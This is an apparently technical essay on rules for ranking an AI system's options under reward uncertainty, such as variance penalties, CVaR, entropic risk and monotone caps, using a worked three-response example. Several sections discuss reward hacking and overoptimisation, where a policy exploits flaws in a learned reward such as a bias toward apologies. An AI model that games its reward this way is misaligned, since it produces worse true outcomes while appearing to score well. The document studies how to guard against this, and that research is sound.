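# Variance penalties and coherent risk measures for acting under reward uncertainty

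## The problem of acting on a reward that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high reward, a numerical grade for what it does. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so engineers fit a model that predicts it from human judgements. The system then acts on predictions that may be wrong. Reward uncertainty is uncertainty about which reward function is right. Researchers represent it with a probability distribution over reward functions or a set of reward models. Each option then has several possible rewards, so an agent needs a rule for combining them into a single score to rank its options.

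One common rule, the variance penalty, takes the mean of the possible rewards and subtracts a multiple of their variance. The idea is old in finance, where critics have long complained that it ranks some gambles badly. Alternatives used in finance include the coherent risk measures, which satisfy four axioms. How far the complaints apply to learned rewards depends on where those rewards come from and how they go wrong.

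### From human comparisons to a reward

The best-known setting for this problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting a language model to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good human-written answers. They then show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For example, when asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred the second answer. The engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a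 number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned language model, now called "the policy", so that its responses score higher.

The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Training fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Because the predictions depend only on differences in reward, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them, and comparisons alone can't determine the zero point. Scores from two reward models therefore can't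 be compared directly, since the models may have different zero points.

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward could drift far from the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Engineers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, the model before optimisation. The policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets the price. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. A small β lets it pile probability on whatever scores highest. Engineers can also skip the training and use best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from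 the policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can look accurate and still fail once a policy optimises against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. The reference policy gives two ordinary responses with probability 0.49 each and a third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward also includes a spurious feature that makes the third response score highest. The reward seems sound on samples from the reference policy because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third hardly ever appears. The exp(r/β) formula multiplies the odds of the third response against the best one, initially 2 to 49, by exp(g/β), where g is the gap in learned reward between them. Once β falls below about 0.31g, the worst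 response is more likely than the best. As β goes to zero, average acceptability drops from 0.74 under the reference policy to 0.4.

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a model in place of human judges, who were too expensive to consult at every step. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies optimised against those smaller models. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted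 like early stopping, in that the policy stopped sooner on the same curve and did not reach a better one, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Part of the gap has a statistical cause. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If a response's learned reward is above average, its true reward is also above average, but on average by only a fraction of that amount. The fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances, so when the variances are equal, half of an apparent gain is noise on average. Under these assumptions, the true reward would still rise with the learned reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed requires noise with a different distribution, or another mechanism.

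A learned reward can be systematically wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Testing can miss such a flaw. Liu and colleagues point out that the optimised policy may produce outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, so accuracy on held-out comparisons reveals little about how well the reward model scores them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows formally that, under certain local conditions, the policy update that raises the learned reward also moves the policy towards responses on which the reward model's loss is higher.

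Acting on a reward estimate that may be wrong can carry a large chance of ending up worse off than at the start. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) simulates a choice among three options in which the worst option also has the least certain estimate. A policy that treated the estimates as correct did worse than picking at random in 39% of 1,000 draws of the estimates.

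Not every reward error does harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that outputs with mediocre reward can attract probability and stall learning for a long time, so an error that lowers their reward may even help. In mathematics and coding, the problem can often be avoided by replacing the learned reward with an automatic checker, although Liu and colleagues note that checkers are of little use for judging tone, helpfulness or safety. When training relies on preferences, overoptimisation is hard to eliminate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across model sizes, and also in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

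More data increases the achievable true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. The best true reward they could reach tracked √log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well for their smallest reward model. √log M rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data, so an agent with a learned reward should expect that reward to remain imperfect.

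### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty in a different setting. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries actions, sees what happens and adjusts, whereas an offline agent learns from data collected once and never interacts with the environment during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this setting in detail. This approach is attractive in healthcare, driving and robotics, where experiments are dangerous or expensive and records may already exist.

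Offline agents can overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. Many algorithms estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. If the estimate for a missing action is far too high, the algorithm selects that action and passes the error back into the values of all the actions that lead to it. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) describes the result as serious overestimation. An online agent would try the action and revise the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. This is why, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field's dominant principle has been conservatism, which means treating whatever the data do not cover as probably bad.

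The source of uncertainty differs somewhat from that in RLHF. The rewards on recorded steps may be known exactly, but the value of an action or the behaviour of the environment is often uncertain. In both cases, the agent maximises an estimate fitted to limited data, which favours actions whose estimates are too high.

### How researchers represent the uncertainty

A single reward model outputs one number, with no indication of how reliable it is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should instead output a probability distribution over the reward of each response. Most work approximates this distribution with a reward model ensemble, in which several models are trained for the same task and their disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar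 and colleagues (2023) trained five models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Other ensembles need less computation because they share one large language model and train only several small output layers on top of it.

A Bayesian method keeps a single model and puts a probability distribution over its parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of these techniques, describes a common version that puts a distribution over only the final linear layer's weights and approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the best-fitting values. The estimated uncertainty is then large for responses whose features the training comparisons did not cover. Other models output a reward distribution directly, as either a mean and variance or a set of quantiles. *RewardUQ* found no method that was best throughout.

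Reward models can disagree on scores because each adds a different constant to them. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better response in each pair, the variance across models averaged 4.22 on chat prompts and 4.71 on reasoning prompts, a typical spread of about two points. For the gap between the better and the worse response, where any constant a model adds to both cancels out, the variance fell to 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. Nearly all the apparent disagreement on reasoning therefore came from differences in these constants. *RewardUQ* recommends keeping scores centred near zero during training for this reason, and calls the step crucial and often overlooked.

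Even honest disagreement is only one kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data or knowledge, and more comparisons can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in outcomes or among human raters, and it remains however much data arrives. Raters differ a good deal: Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. The variance of a prediction splits exactly into the two parts:

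total variance = variance, across models, of each model's prediction + average, across models, of the randomness each model predicts.

Suppose ten models all predict that people will split evenly between two responses. The variance of an individual verdict is 0.25, and all of it is aleatoric. If five models instead predict that everyone will prefer the first response and five predict that everyone will prefer the second, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic. Only in the second case would more data reduce the variance, and only then is the variance a sign that the reward may be wrong.

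How to treat rater noise is a modelling choice. The standard Bradley–Terry set-up gives each response one fixed true reward and puts all the noise in the annotators' choices, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some newer models track both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents both in one model, using random features for ambiguity in the preferences and random final-layer weights for epistemic uncertainty. A cautious agent whose uncertainty measure includes rater noise will avoid responses on which people reasonably differ, even when it can accurately predict how they differ.

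### What "the random reward" can mean

Papers on risk and reward apply similar formulas to three different random quantities. The first is a single response's score across reward models, which an ensemble in RLHF supplies. The second is a policy's expected return across reward functions, which averages over everything the policy might do before reward functions are compared. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses this second quantity. It infers from demonstrations a distribution over the reward functions the demonstrator might have had in mind, then computes the policy's expected return under each. The third is the outcome under one fixed reward function, which varies because the environment or the policy's own choices are random.

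The scores of individual responses can vary across reward models even when a policy's expected return does not. Suppose a policy returns response X or response Y with equal probability. One reward model scores X at 0 and Y at 4, and another scores X at 4 and Y at 0. Each response's score has a variance of 4 across the models, but the policy's expected return is 2 under both, so its variance is zero. Under either model, the outcome also has a variance of 4, but this comes from the policy's random choice of response rather than uncertainty about the reward.

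Reward uncertainty concerns how a response's score varies across reward models and how a policy's return varies across reward functions. Many papers with "risk" in the title instead measure the spread of outcomes under a fixed reward, and their results do not automatically apply to reward uncertainty. Brown and colleagues make this distinction in their own field, where several "risk-averse" methods address randomness in the environment's transitions but not uncertainty about the reward. Hahami and colleagues observe that the distinction is easier to keep in RLHF because a language model's environment is deterministic, since each new token is appended to the text.

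### Responses A, B and C

We can compare the rules with a small example in which five equally credible reward models score three responses to the same prompt on a common scale.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

The variance is the population variance, which divides by the number of models. B has four scores 1 below the mean and one 4 above it, so its variance is (4 × 1 + 16)/5 = 4. C has the same variance because its scores lie the same distances from the mean in the opposite directions.

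Nobody knows which model is right, or whether any of them is. The fifth may reflect something real that the other four do not, or it may have learned a quirk like the bias toward apologies. The stakes also matter. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The agent has these fifteen numbers and must choose one response.

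## Mean minus variance: what the rule assumes

### From portfolios to reward models

The variance penalty comes from the theory of investment. In *Portfolio Selection*, Markowitz (1952) rejected the rule that an investor should maximise expected return, because it never favours spreading money across several securities over putting it all into the one with the highest expected return. Holding many securities does not remove all the risk, because their returns tend to move together. Sixty railway stocks, for example, are likely to do badly at the same time. Markowitz therefore treated the variance of a portfolio's return as undesirable in itself. His rule picks out the "efficient" portfolios, which offer the highest mean for their variance and the lowest variance for their mean. It has no λ, and leaves the investor to choose among these portfolios.

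Tobin's *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958) used a similar trade-off to explain why people hold cash when bonds pay interest and cash does not. An investor unsure about future interest rates may lose money on bonds, so every dollar moved from cash into bonds raises both the expected return and the risk.

Putting a price λ on each unit of variance turns the trade-off into a single score. Coste and colleagues applied that score to reward model ensembles under the name "uncertainty-weighted optimisation", crediting the idea to papers from 2019 to 2021. If k models give a response the rewards r₁, …, r_k, with mean r̄, its score is

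r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)².

The penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting one faulty model. If a single model badly overrates a response, it raises the mean but also the variance. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5. At that setting, A scores 2 − 0 = 2, while B and C each score 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The agent chooses A, even though no model rates B below A.

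In finance, Markowitz applied the rule to a whole portfolio, whose variance depends partly on how its parts vary together. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation instead applies it to the reward of each response separately.

### Quadratic utility

Economists usually judge such rules against expected utility theory, which assigns a utility u(x) to each payoff x and picks the option with the highest average utility. The theory follows from a few axioms about consistent preferences. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, review the long argument over whether ranking by mean and variance can be squared with it. With no restriction on the distributions, it can be only if utility is quadratic. Taking u(x) = 2ax − x², average utility is

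2aμ − μ² − σ²,

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance.

This utility peaks at x = a and then falls, so beyond a the agent would prefer a smaller payoff. Johnstone and Lindley show that avoiding this problem requires every possible payoff, not just the mean, to lie below a. They note that this rules out the high payoffs that may interest a decision-maker most.

This limit applies to our three responses. Under quadratic utility, the weight on variance, in units of the mean, is 1/(2(a − μ)), which rises as the mean approaches a, whereas λ stays fixed. B and C have a mean of 3, where a weight of 0.5 requires a = 4. But with a = 4, a reward of 7 has utility 7 and a reward of 2 has utility 12, so the agent would prefer the lower reward. For utility to keep rising across all fifteen scores, a must be at least 7. At a = 7, A has an average utility of 24, while B and C each have 29. B and C stay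 ahead for any larger a, so no quadratic utility that increases with reward across all these scores can justify choosing A.

### Normally distributed rewards

The rule is easier to defend if the uncertain reward follows a normal distribution. Johnstone and Lindley show that an agent with exponential utility, 1 − exp(−κx), ranks normal payoffs by μ − κσ²/2, which is exactly a variance penalty with λ = κ/2. This utility function bends more sharply for larger κ and rises for every x, so extra reward never does harm.

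Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula by imagining an adversary who can shift the reward distribution towards low values but is penalised for each departure from the original. For any distribution, the resulting score is the entropic risk, −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)], where a smaller temperature τ means more caution. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ²/(2τ), so λ = 1/(2τ). They suggest setting τ equal to the KL coefficient β, which would leave no λ to tune, but acknowledge that the two play different roles and need not match.

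Normality also makes the rival criteria similar. A lower quantile is the value that the reward falls below with a chosen small probability, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Any normal reward can be written as μ + σZ, where Z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The 10% quantile of Z is −1.28, and the average of its worst 10% is −1.755. Multiplying these values by σ and adding μ gives the scores below.

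| Criterion | Score of a normal reward | Effect on the penalty of doubling σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | μ − 1.28σ | doubles |
| CVaR at 10% | μ − 1.755σ | doubles |
| Lowest of five models, on average | μ − 1.16σ | doubles |
| Entropic risk | μ − σ²/(2τ) | quadruples |
| Variance penalty | μ − λσ² | quadruples |

If every reward were normal, the criteria would differ only in how fast the penalty grows with σ, but that can still change decisions. Suppose one option has σ = 1 and another has σ = 4. To be chosen, the riskier option needs a mean at least 5.27 higher under CVaR at 10%, and at least 7.5 higher under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5. If the standard deviations are instead 0.2 and 0.6, the required difference is 0.70 under CVaR and only 0.16 under the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore penalizes small disagreements less than CVaR does, and large ones more.

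The larger dispute is about rewards that are not normally distributed. B and C have the same mean and variance, so a normal approximation gives both a CVaR at 10% of 3 − 3.51 = −0.51. The actual values are 2 for B and −1 for C. The approximation is too low for B, which no model scores below 2, and too high for C.

Distributions with separate clumps arise easily. If a response may or may not have triggered a flaw in the reward model, its reward is a mixture of two distributions, one for each case. Johnstone and Lindley point out that a mixture of normals is typically not normal. In finance, a pending lawsuit can have the same effect on a company's value. The economists John Chipman and David Baron replied that investors can ignore deliberate gambles between assets, because a cautious investor does better by holding some of each, and a portfolio of jointly normal assets is itself normal. A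 similar argument works for a policy's expected reward, which is a weighted average of its responses' rewards, but only if those rewards are jointly normal. A flaw that may or may not be present breaks that assumption.

### Small risks

For other utilities and distributions, the rule may still be a good approximation. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) responds to the academic complaint that mean and variance are inadequate measures of utility. It accepts that if the complaint is right, the method merely gives "the wrong answer at low cost", but argues that expected utility can sometimes be closely approximated from the mean and variance.

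The reason is that any smooth utility function looks almost quadratic over a short enough range. Expanding it around the mean shows that the sure reward an agent would accept in place of a gamble is approximately

μ − ½ · [−u″(μ)/u′(μ)] · σ².

The term in square brackets is the Arrow–Pratt measure of how sharply utility bends at the mean, and λ is half of it. For most utility functions this measure changes with the mean, so a single λ fits only options with similar means.

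When the spread is wide, the terms the approximation leaves out matter. Hahami and colleagues write entropic risk as a series whose first two terms are the mean and the variance penalty. The next term is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by 6τ². With τ = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, this term adds 2 to B's score and subtracts 2 from C's. The variance penalty is also 2, so the first omitted term is as large as the penalty the rule keeps.

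If every deviation from the mean shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance penalty falls to 0.02 and the next term to 0.002. The approximation is now good, but a penalty of 0.02 will rarely change which response is chosen. The small-risk defence is therefore most secure when the penalty has the least effect on the choice. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) recall the general result in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that an expected-utility maximiser behaves almost as if only the mean mattered when gambles are small enough.

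### An argument from axioms

Pomatto and colleagues also derive the variance penalty without assuming a utility function or a normal distribution. They ask which scores meet three requirements:

- A certain reward scores its own value.
- Spreading a gamble out without changing its mean never raises its score.
- The score of the sum of two independent gambles is the sum of their scores.

They prove that the only such scores have the form "mean minus k times variance", with k at least zero. The proof uses the fact that if X and Y have the same mean and X has the smaller variance, then there is some independent noise Z such that every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers X + Z to Y + Z. By the second requirement, X + Z scores at least as high as Y + Z. The third lets us cancel the score of Z from both sides, so X scores at least as high as Y. A further step shows that gambles with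 equal means and variances score the same. Since the variances of independent gambles add, the penalty must be proportional to the variance.

A second theorem weakens the case. Pomatto and colleagues replace the requirement about spreading with the requirement that a gamble score at least as high as another if it is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. Only the mean then meets all the requirements. Under their conditions, a score that adds up over independent gambles cannot both penalise variance and always rank a better distribution at least as high.

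Both theorems cover every gamble with finite moments, including some with such heavy tails that their entropic risk is minus infinity. An ensemble produces a finite list of scores, so its rewards are bounded. For bounded rewards, entropic risk meets the requirements of both theorems and penalises uncertainty. For an ensemble, the axioms therefore do not require the variance penalty, and the requirements of the second theorem do not conflict.

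The requirement about sums is also less natural for learned rewards than it looks. It is reasonable when a policy answers two unrelated prompts and the reward errors are independent. But a reward model that overrates apologies will make related errors on many prompts, and the requirement does not apply to that case.

### Subtracting the variance, subtracting the standard deviation and dividing by the variance

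Several methods with similar names use the variance differently. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) subtract a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. They first deduct the average uncertainty of the samples seen so far from each standard deviation, so a response loses reward only if it is more uncertain than usual. Without that adjustment, a weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation gives B and C a score of 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as A.

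Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the estimated reward gives a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds. If the error is normally distributed, the true reward of a given response exceeds the estimate minus 1.28σ nine times out of ten. The guarantee weakens when an agent searches for the response with the highest bound, because the search tends to select responses whose rewards were overestimated.

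A confidence bound does not need an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, bound the gap between the true and the learned reward, up to a constant, by

b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

Here e is the vector that the reward model's last layer uses to represent the prompt and response, M summarises those vectors across the training data, and b grows with the confidence required. As with a Bayesian final layer, the bound is wide for responses unlike the training data. Its proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real model the bound is a guide to uncertainty without a strict guarantee.

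The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, while the variance has those units squared. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². It is discussing variance across responses, but the same arithmetic applies across models. If we divide all fifteen scores by four and keep λ = 0.5, A scores 0.5 while B and C score 0.625, so the ranking reverses. A penalty on the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the rewards, so the ranking would not change. However, unlike variances, the standard deviations of independent rewards do not add. Two independent rewards with a standard deviation of 2 each have a sum with a standard deviation of 2.83, not 4.

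*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) divides the reward by its variance instead of subtracting a variance penalty. It constrains changes to a response's probability more tightly when the response's reward is more uncertain. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(R/(βσ²)), where R is the estimated reward, σ² is its variance, and β here sets the strength of the constraint. As written, the formula depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards, since adding 10 to every reward helps low-variance responses most. The underlying optimization problem does not depend on the zero point, so a baseline must be subtracted from the reward before dividing by the variance.

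In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee and colleagues include that baseline and score each response by

(R − c)/σ²,

where c is the average reward for the prompt, weighting each response by 1/σ². They set out to minimise the chance that an update fails to improve the true reward. With normal errors, that chance depends only on the ratio of the expected gain to its standard deviation, which resembles the Sharpe ratio that investors use to compare funds. When the errors on different responses are independent, the safest small update changes each probability in proportion to this score.

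The score is undefined for A, whose variance is zero, so in practice a method of this kind needs a minimum variance. If we give A a variance of 1, the baseline is 2.33, A scores −0.33, and B and C each score 0.17, so the policy moves towards B and C. With the same numbers, subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.5 for A and 1 for each of B and C, which favours A.

The two approaches also treat an uncertain, mediocre response differently. Subtraction lowers its score, as if uncertainty were evidence that it is bad, while division moves its score towards zero, so the policy leaves its probability roughly unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a variant of the second approach. It converts the width of each reward's prediction interval into a noise variance, subtracts the average noise from the observed variance to estimate how much the true rewards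 differ, and gives noisier samples less weight in training.

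## How a variance penalty misjudges good and bad surprises

### When a higher rating lowers the score

At λ = 0.5 the variance penalty ranks A above B, although no model rates A higher than B. The rule therefore violates monotonicity, the requirement that an option at least as good as another under every possible reward should score at least as high. B's score of 1 is also lower than every rating the models gave it.

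To see where the trouble starts, take A and raise only Model 5's rating, from 2 to 2 + x. The mean becomes 2 + x/5 and the variance 4x²/25, so at λ = 0.5 the score is

2 + 0.2x − 0.08x².

The score rises to 2.125 when Model 5's rating reaches 3.25, then falls as the rating increases further. At a rating of 4.5 the score is back to 2, and above 4.5 it is lower than every model's rating of the response. If Model 5 rated the response 12, the score would be −4.

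The same thing happens in any ensemble. With n equally credible models, raising model j's rating rⱼ changes the score at the rate

(1/n) · [1 − 2λ(rⱼ − r̄)].

The 1 in the brackets is the gain from a higher mean, and the other term is the loss from a higher variance. The loss exceeds the gain when the rating is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point at λ = 0.5. Model 5 rates B 4 points above the mean, so each extra point from that model lowers B's score by about 0.6.

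A smaller λ moves the threshold without removing it. B scores above A once λ is below 0.25, but while λ is above 0.125, a slightly lower rating from Model 5 would still raise B's score. If all ratings lie in a range of known width w, keeping λ at or below 1/(2w) guarantees monotonicity. Our fifteen ratings run from −1 to 7, a width of 8, so the limit is 0.0625. At that limit, the penalty on B and C is only a quarter of a point.

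How often models in an ensemble cross the threshold depends on how much they disagree. Banerjee and colleagues measured the gaps between better and worse responses. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed across models and λ is 0.5, about a quarter of the models would lie above the threshold on a typical chat prompt, and almost none would on a typical reasoning prompt.

Subtracting k standard deviations instead of a multiple of the variance has a similar defect, with a limit that depends on the size of the ensemble. Raising model j's rating now lowers the score if that rating is more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. One model out of n can be at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, because the other models must balance its deviation and their own deviations add to the variance. The rule is therefore monotone for every possible set of ratings only if

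k ≤ 1/√(n − 1).

The limit is 0.5 for five models, 0.33 for ten and about 0.1 for a hundred. B tied with A at k = 0.5 because it is exactly at the extreme, with one rating two standard deviations above the mean. A lower confidence bound with k = 1.28 is over the limit for an ensemble of any size, and it gives B a score of 0.44.

### Borch's paradox and stochastic dominance

Economists have known about this defect for decades. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch published the best-known version of the argument in 1969, and Johnstone and Lindley illustrate it with two lottery tickets. One ticket pays 25 or −5 with equal probability, and the other pays 45 or −5 with equal probability. The second ticket is better because it has the same chance of winning, the same loss and a bigger prize. The first ticket has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while the second has a mean of 20 and a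 variance of 625. A variance penalty with λ = 0.025 scores both tickets at 4.375, and any larger λ gives the worse ticket the higher score.

Borch showed how to build such a pair for any two combinations of mean and standard deviation that differ in both respects. Both options pay the same amount x with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one pays y₁ and the other y₂. Solving for the required means and standard deviations gives

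p = (μ₂ − μ₁)² / [(μ₂ − μ₁)² + (σ₂ − σ₁)²],

y₂ − y₁ = [(μ₂ − μ₁)² + (σ₂ − σ₁)²] / (μ₂ − μ₁).

In each of Borch's pairs, the option with the higher mean has the bigger prize, so nobody could sensibly be indifferent between the two. A and B are one such pair. Their means are 2 and 3 and their standard deviations are 0 and 2, so the formulas give p = 0.2, a shared payoff of 2, and prizes of 2 and 7.

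Borch concluded that nobody can draw indifference curves for mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. In their reading, the construction shows that a sensible person can't be indifferent between the gambles in *every* pair with the stated means and variances, though some such pairs may be equally good. Baron replied in 1977 that one of Borch's payoffs always falls where quadratic utility is declining, so the counterexamples disappear if we exclude such payoffs in advance. An investor may be able to do that, but it is harder for someone training a policy against an ensemble, because the training searches for responses with unusually high ratings.

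Johnstone and Lindley add their own objection, that the variance penalty violates what they call Buridan's axiom. Under this axiom, someone indifferent between two gambles should also be indifferent to choosing between them by coin toss. At λ = 0.025 the two lottery tickets tie at 4.375, but a coin toss between them has a mean of 15 and a variance of 450, so it scores 3.75. The extra variance comes from the difference between the tickets' means. This objection is weaker than Borch's because it relies on a principle of expected utility theory that some other risk measures, including CVaR, also violate.

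More generally, choosing A is a mistake because B first-order stochastically dominates it, meaning that B is at least as likely to exceed every threshold. Both gambles are certain to reach 2, and only B has any chance of exceeding it. Pomatto and colleagues give an equivalent definition, that every increasing utility function assigns the dominant gamble at least as high an average utility. An agent that picks A therefore cannot be maximising the average of any utility function that increases with reward.

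Dominance can hold even when the models rank two responses differently. Suppose a fourth response had ratings of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Model 1 rates it above B, so monotonicity alone does not rank them. But sorted from lowest to highest, its ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and B's are 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, so B's are at least as high in every position. When the models are equally credible, this comparison of sorted ratings is exactly first-order dominance.

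Second-order dominance is a weaker relation, which requires only that all increasing utility functions with diminishing returns agree on the ranking. Ogryczak and Ruszczynski note in *From Stochastic Dominance to Mean-Risk Models* that mean-variance rankings are in general inconsistent with stochastic dominance, though they have the practical advantage of reducing each choice to two numbers.

Background noise partly justifies using those two numbers. Pomatto and colleagues' axioms for the variance penalty rest on a result about noise, which has a counterpart for means. Adding suitable independent noise to two gambles makes the one with the higher mean first-order dominant, though the noise may have to be large. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, their construction uses noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 to make accepting the bet dominate declining it.

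B dominates A, and adding the same independent noise to both preserves that dominance, so general uncertainty about the reward scale or the rest of the world can't reverse the ranking. A can be preferable only if the error depends on which response the agent chooses.

### Capping the ratings

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2009), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, repair the variance penalty with preferences that agree with it wherever it is monotone and are its best monotone approximation elsewhere. *Dynamically Optimal Portfolios for Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* describes these preferences as the minimal modification that respects a rational ordering of investments.

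In practice the repair is a cap. For each option, find the level κ at which

E[(κ − r)⁺] = 1/(2λ),

where (κ − r)⁺ is the amount by which the rating falls short of κ, or zero if it does not. Lower every rating above κ to κ, then apply the variance penalty as usual. For B at λ = 0.5, the average shortfall must equal 1. Four of the five models rate B at 2, so (4/5)(κ − 2) = 1 and κ = 3.25. The capped ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3.25, with a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 0.25, and the score is 2.125.

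That is the peak we found when raising Model 5's rating step by step. The capped rule gives an option the highest score it could reach if the agent could throw away reward under any of the models. Throwing away reward is never an improvement, so if doing so raises an option's score, the original score must have been too low.

For C, κ is exactly 4. None of C's ratings exceeds 4, so the cap leaves C at 1. The capped rule therefore ranks B above A and A above C.

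The same score also comes from a worst-case calculation with an adversary, like the one behind entropic risk but with a different cost. Here the adversary lowers the expected reward by changing the probability of each model being right from 1/n to some qᵢ. The score is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for

Σ qᵢrᵢ + (1/(4λ)) · Σ (qᵢ − 1/n)² / (1/n).

The second sum is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old. If the qᵢ need only add up to 1, the adversary's best choice is

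qᵢ = (1/n) · [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − r̄)],

and the total works out to r̄ − λσ², the ordinary variance penalty. This qᵢ is also the rate at which the score changes when model i's rating rises. Once a rating is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, that rate is negative, and so is the "probability" assigned to the model.

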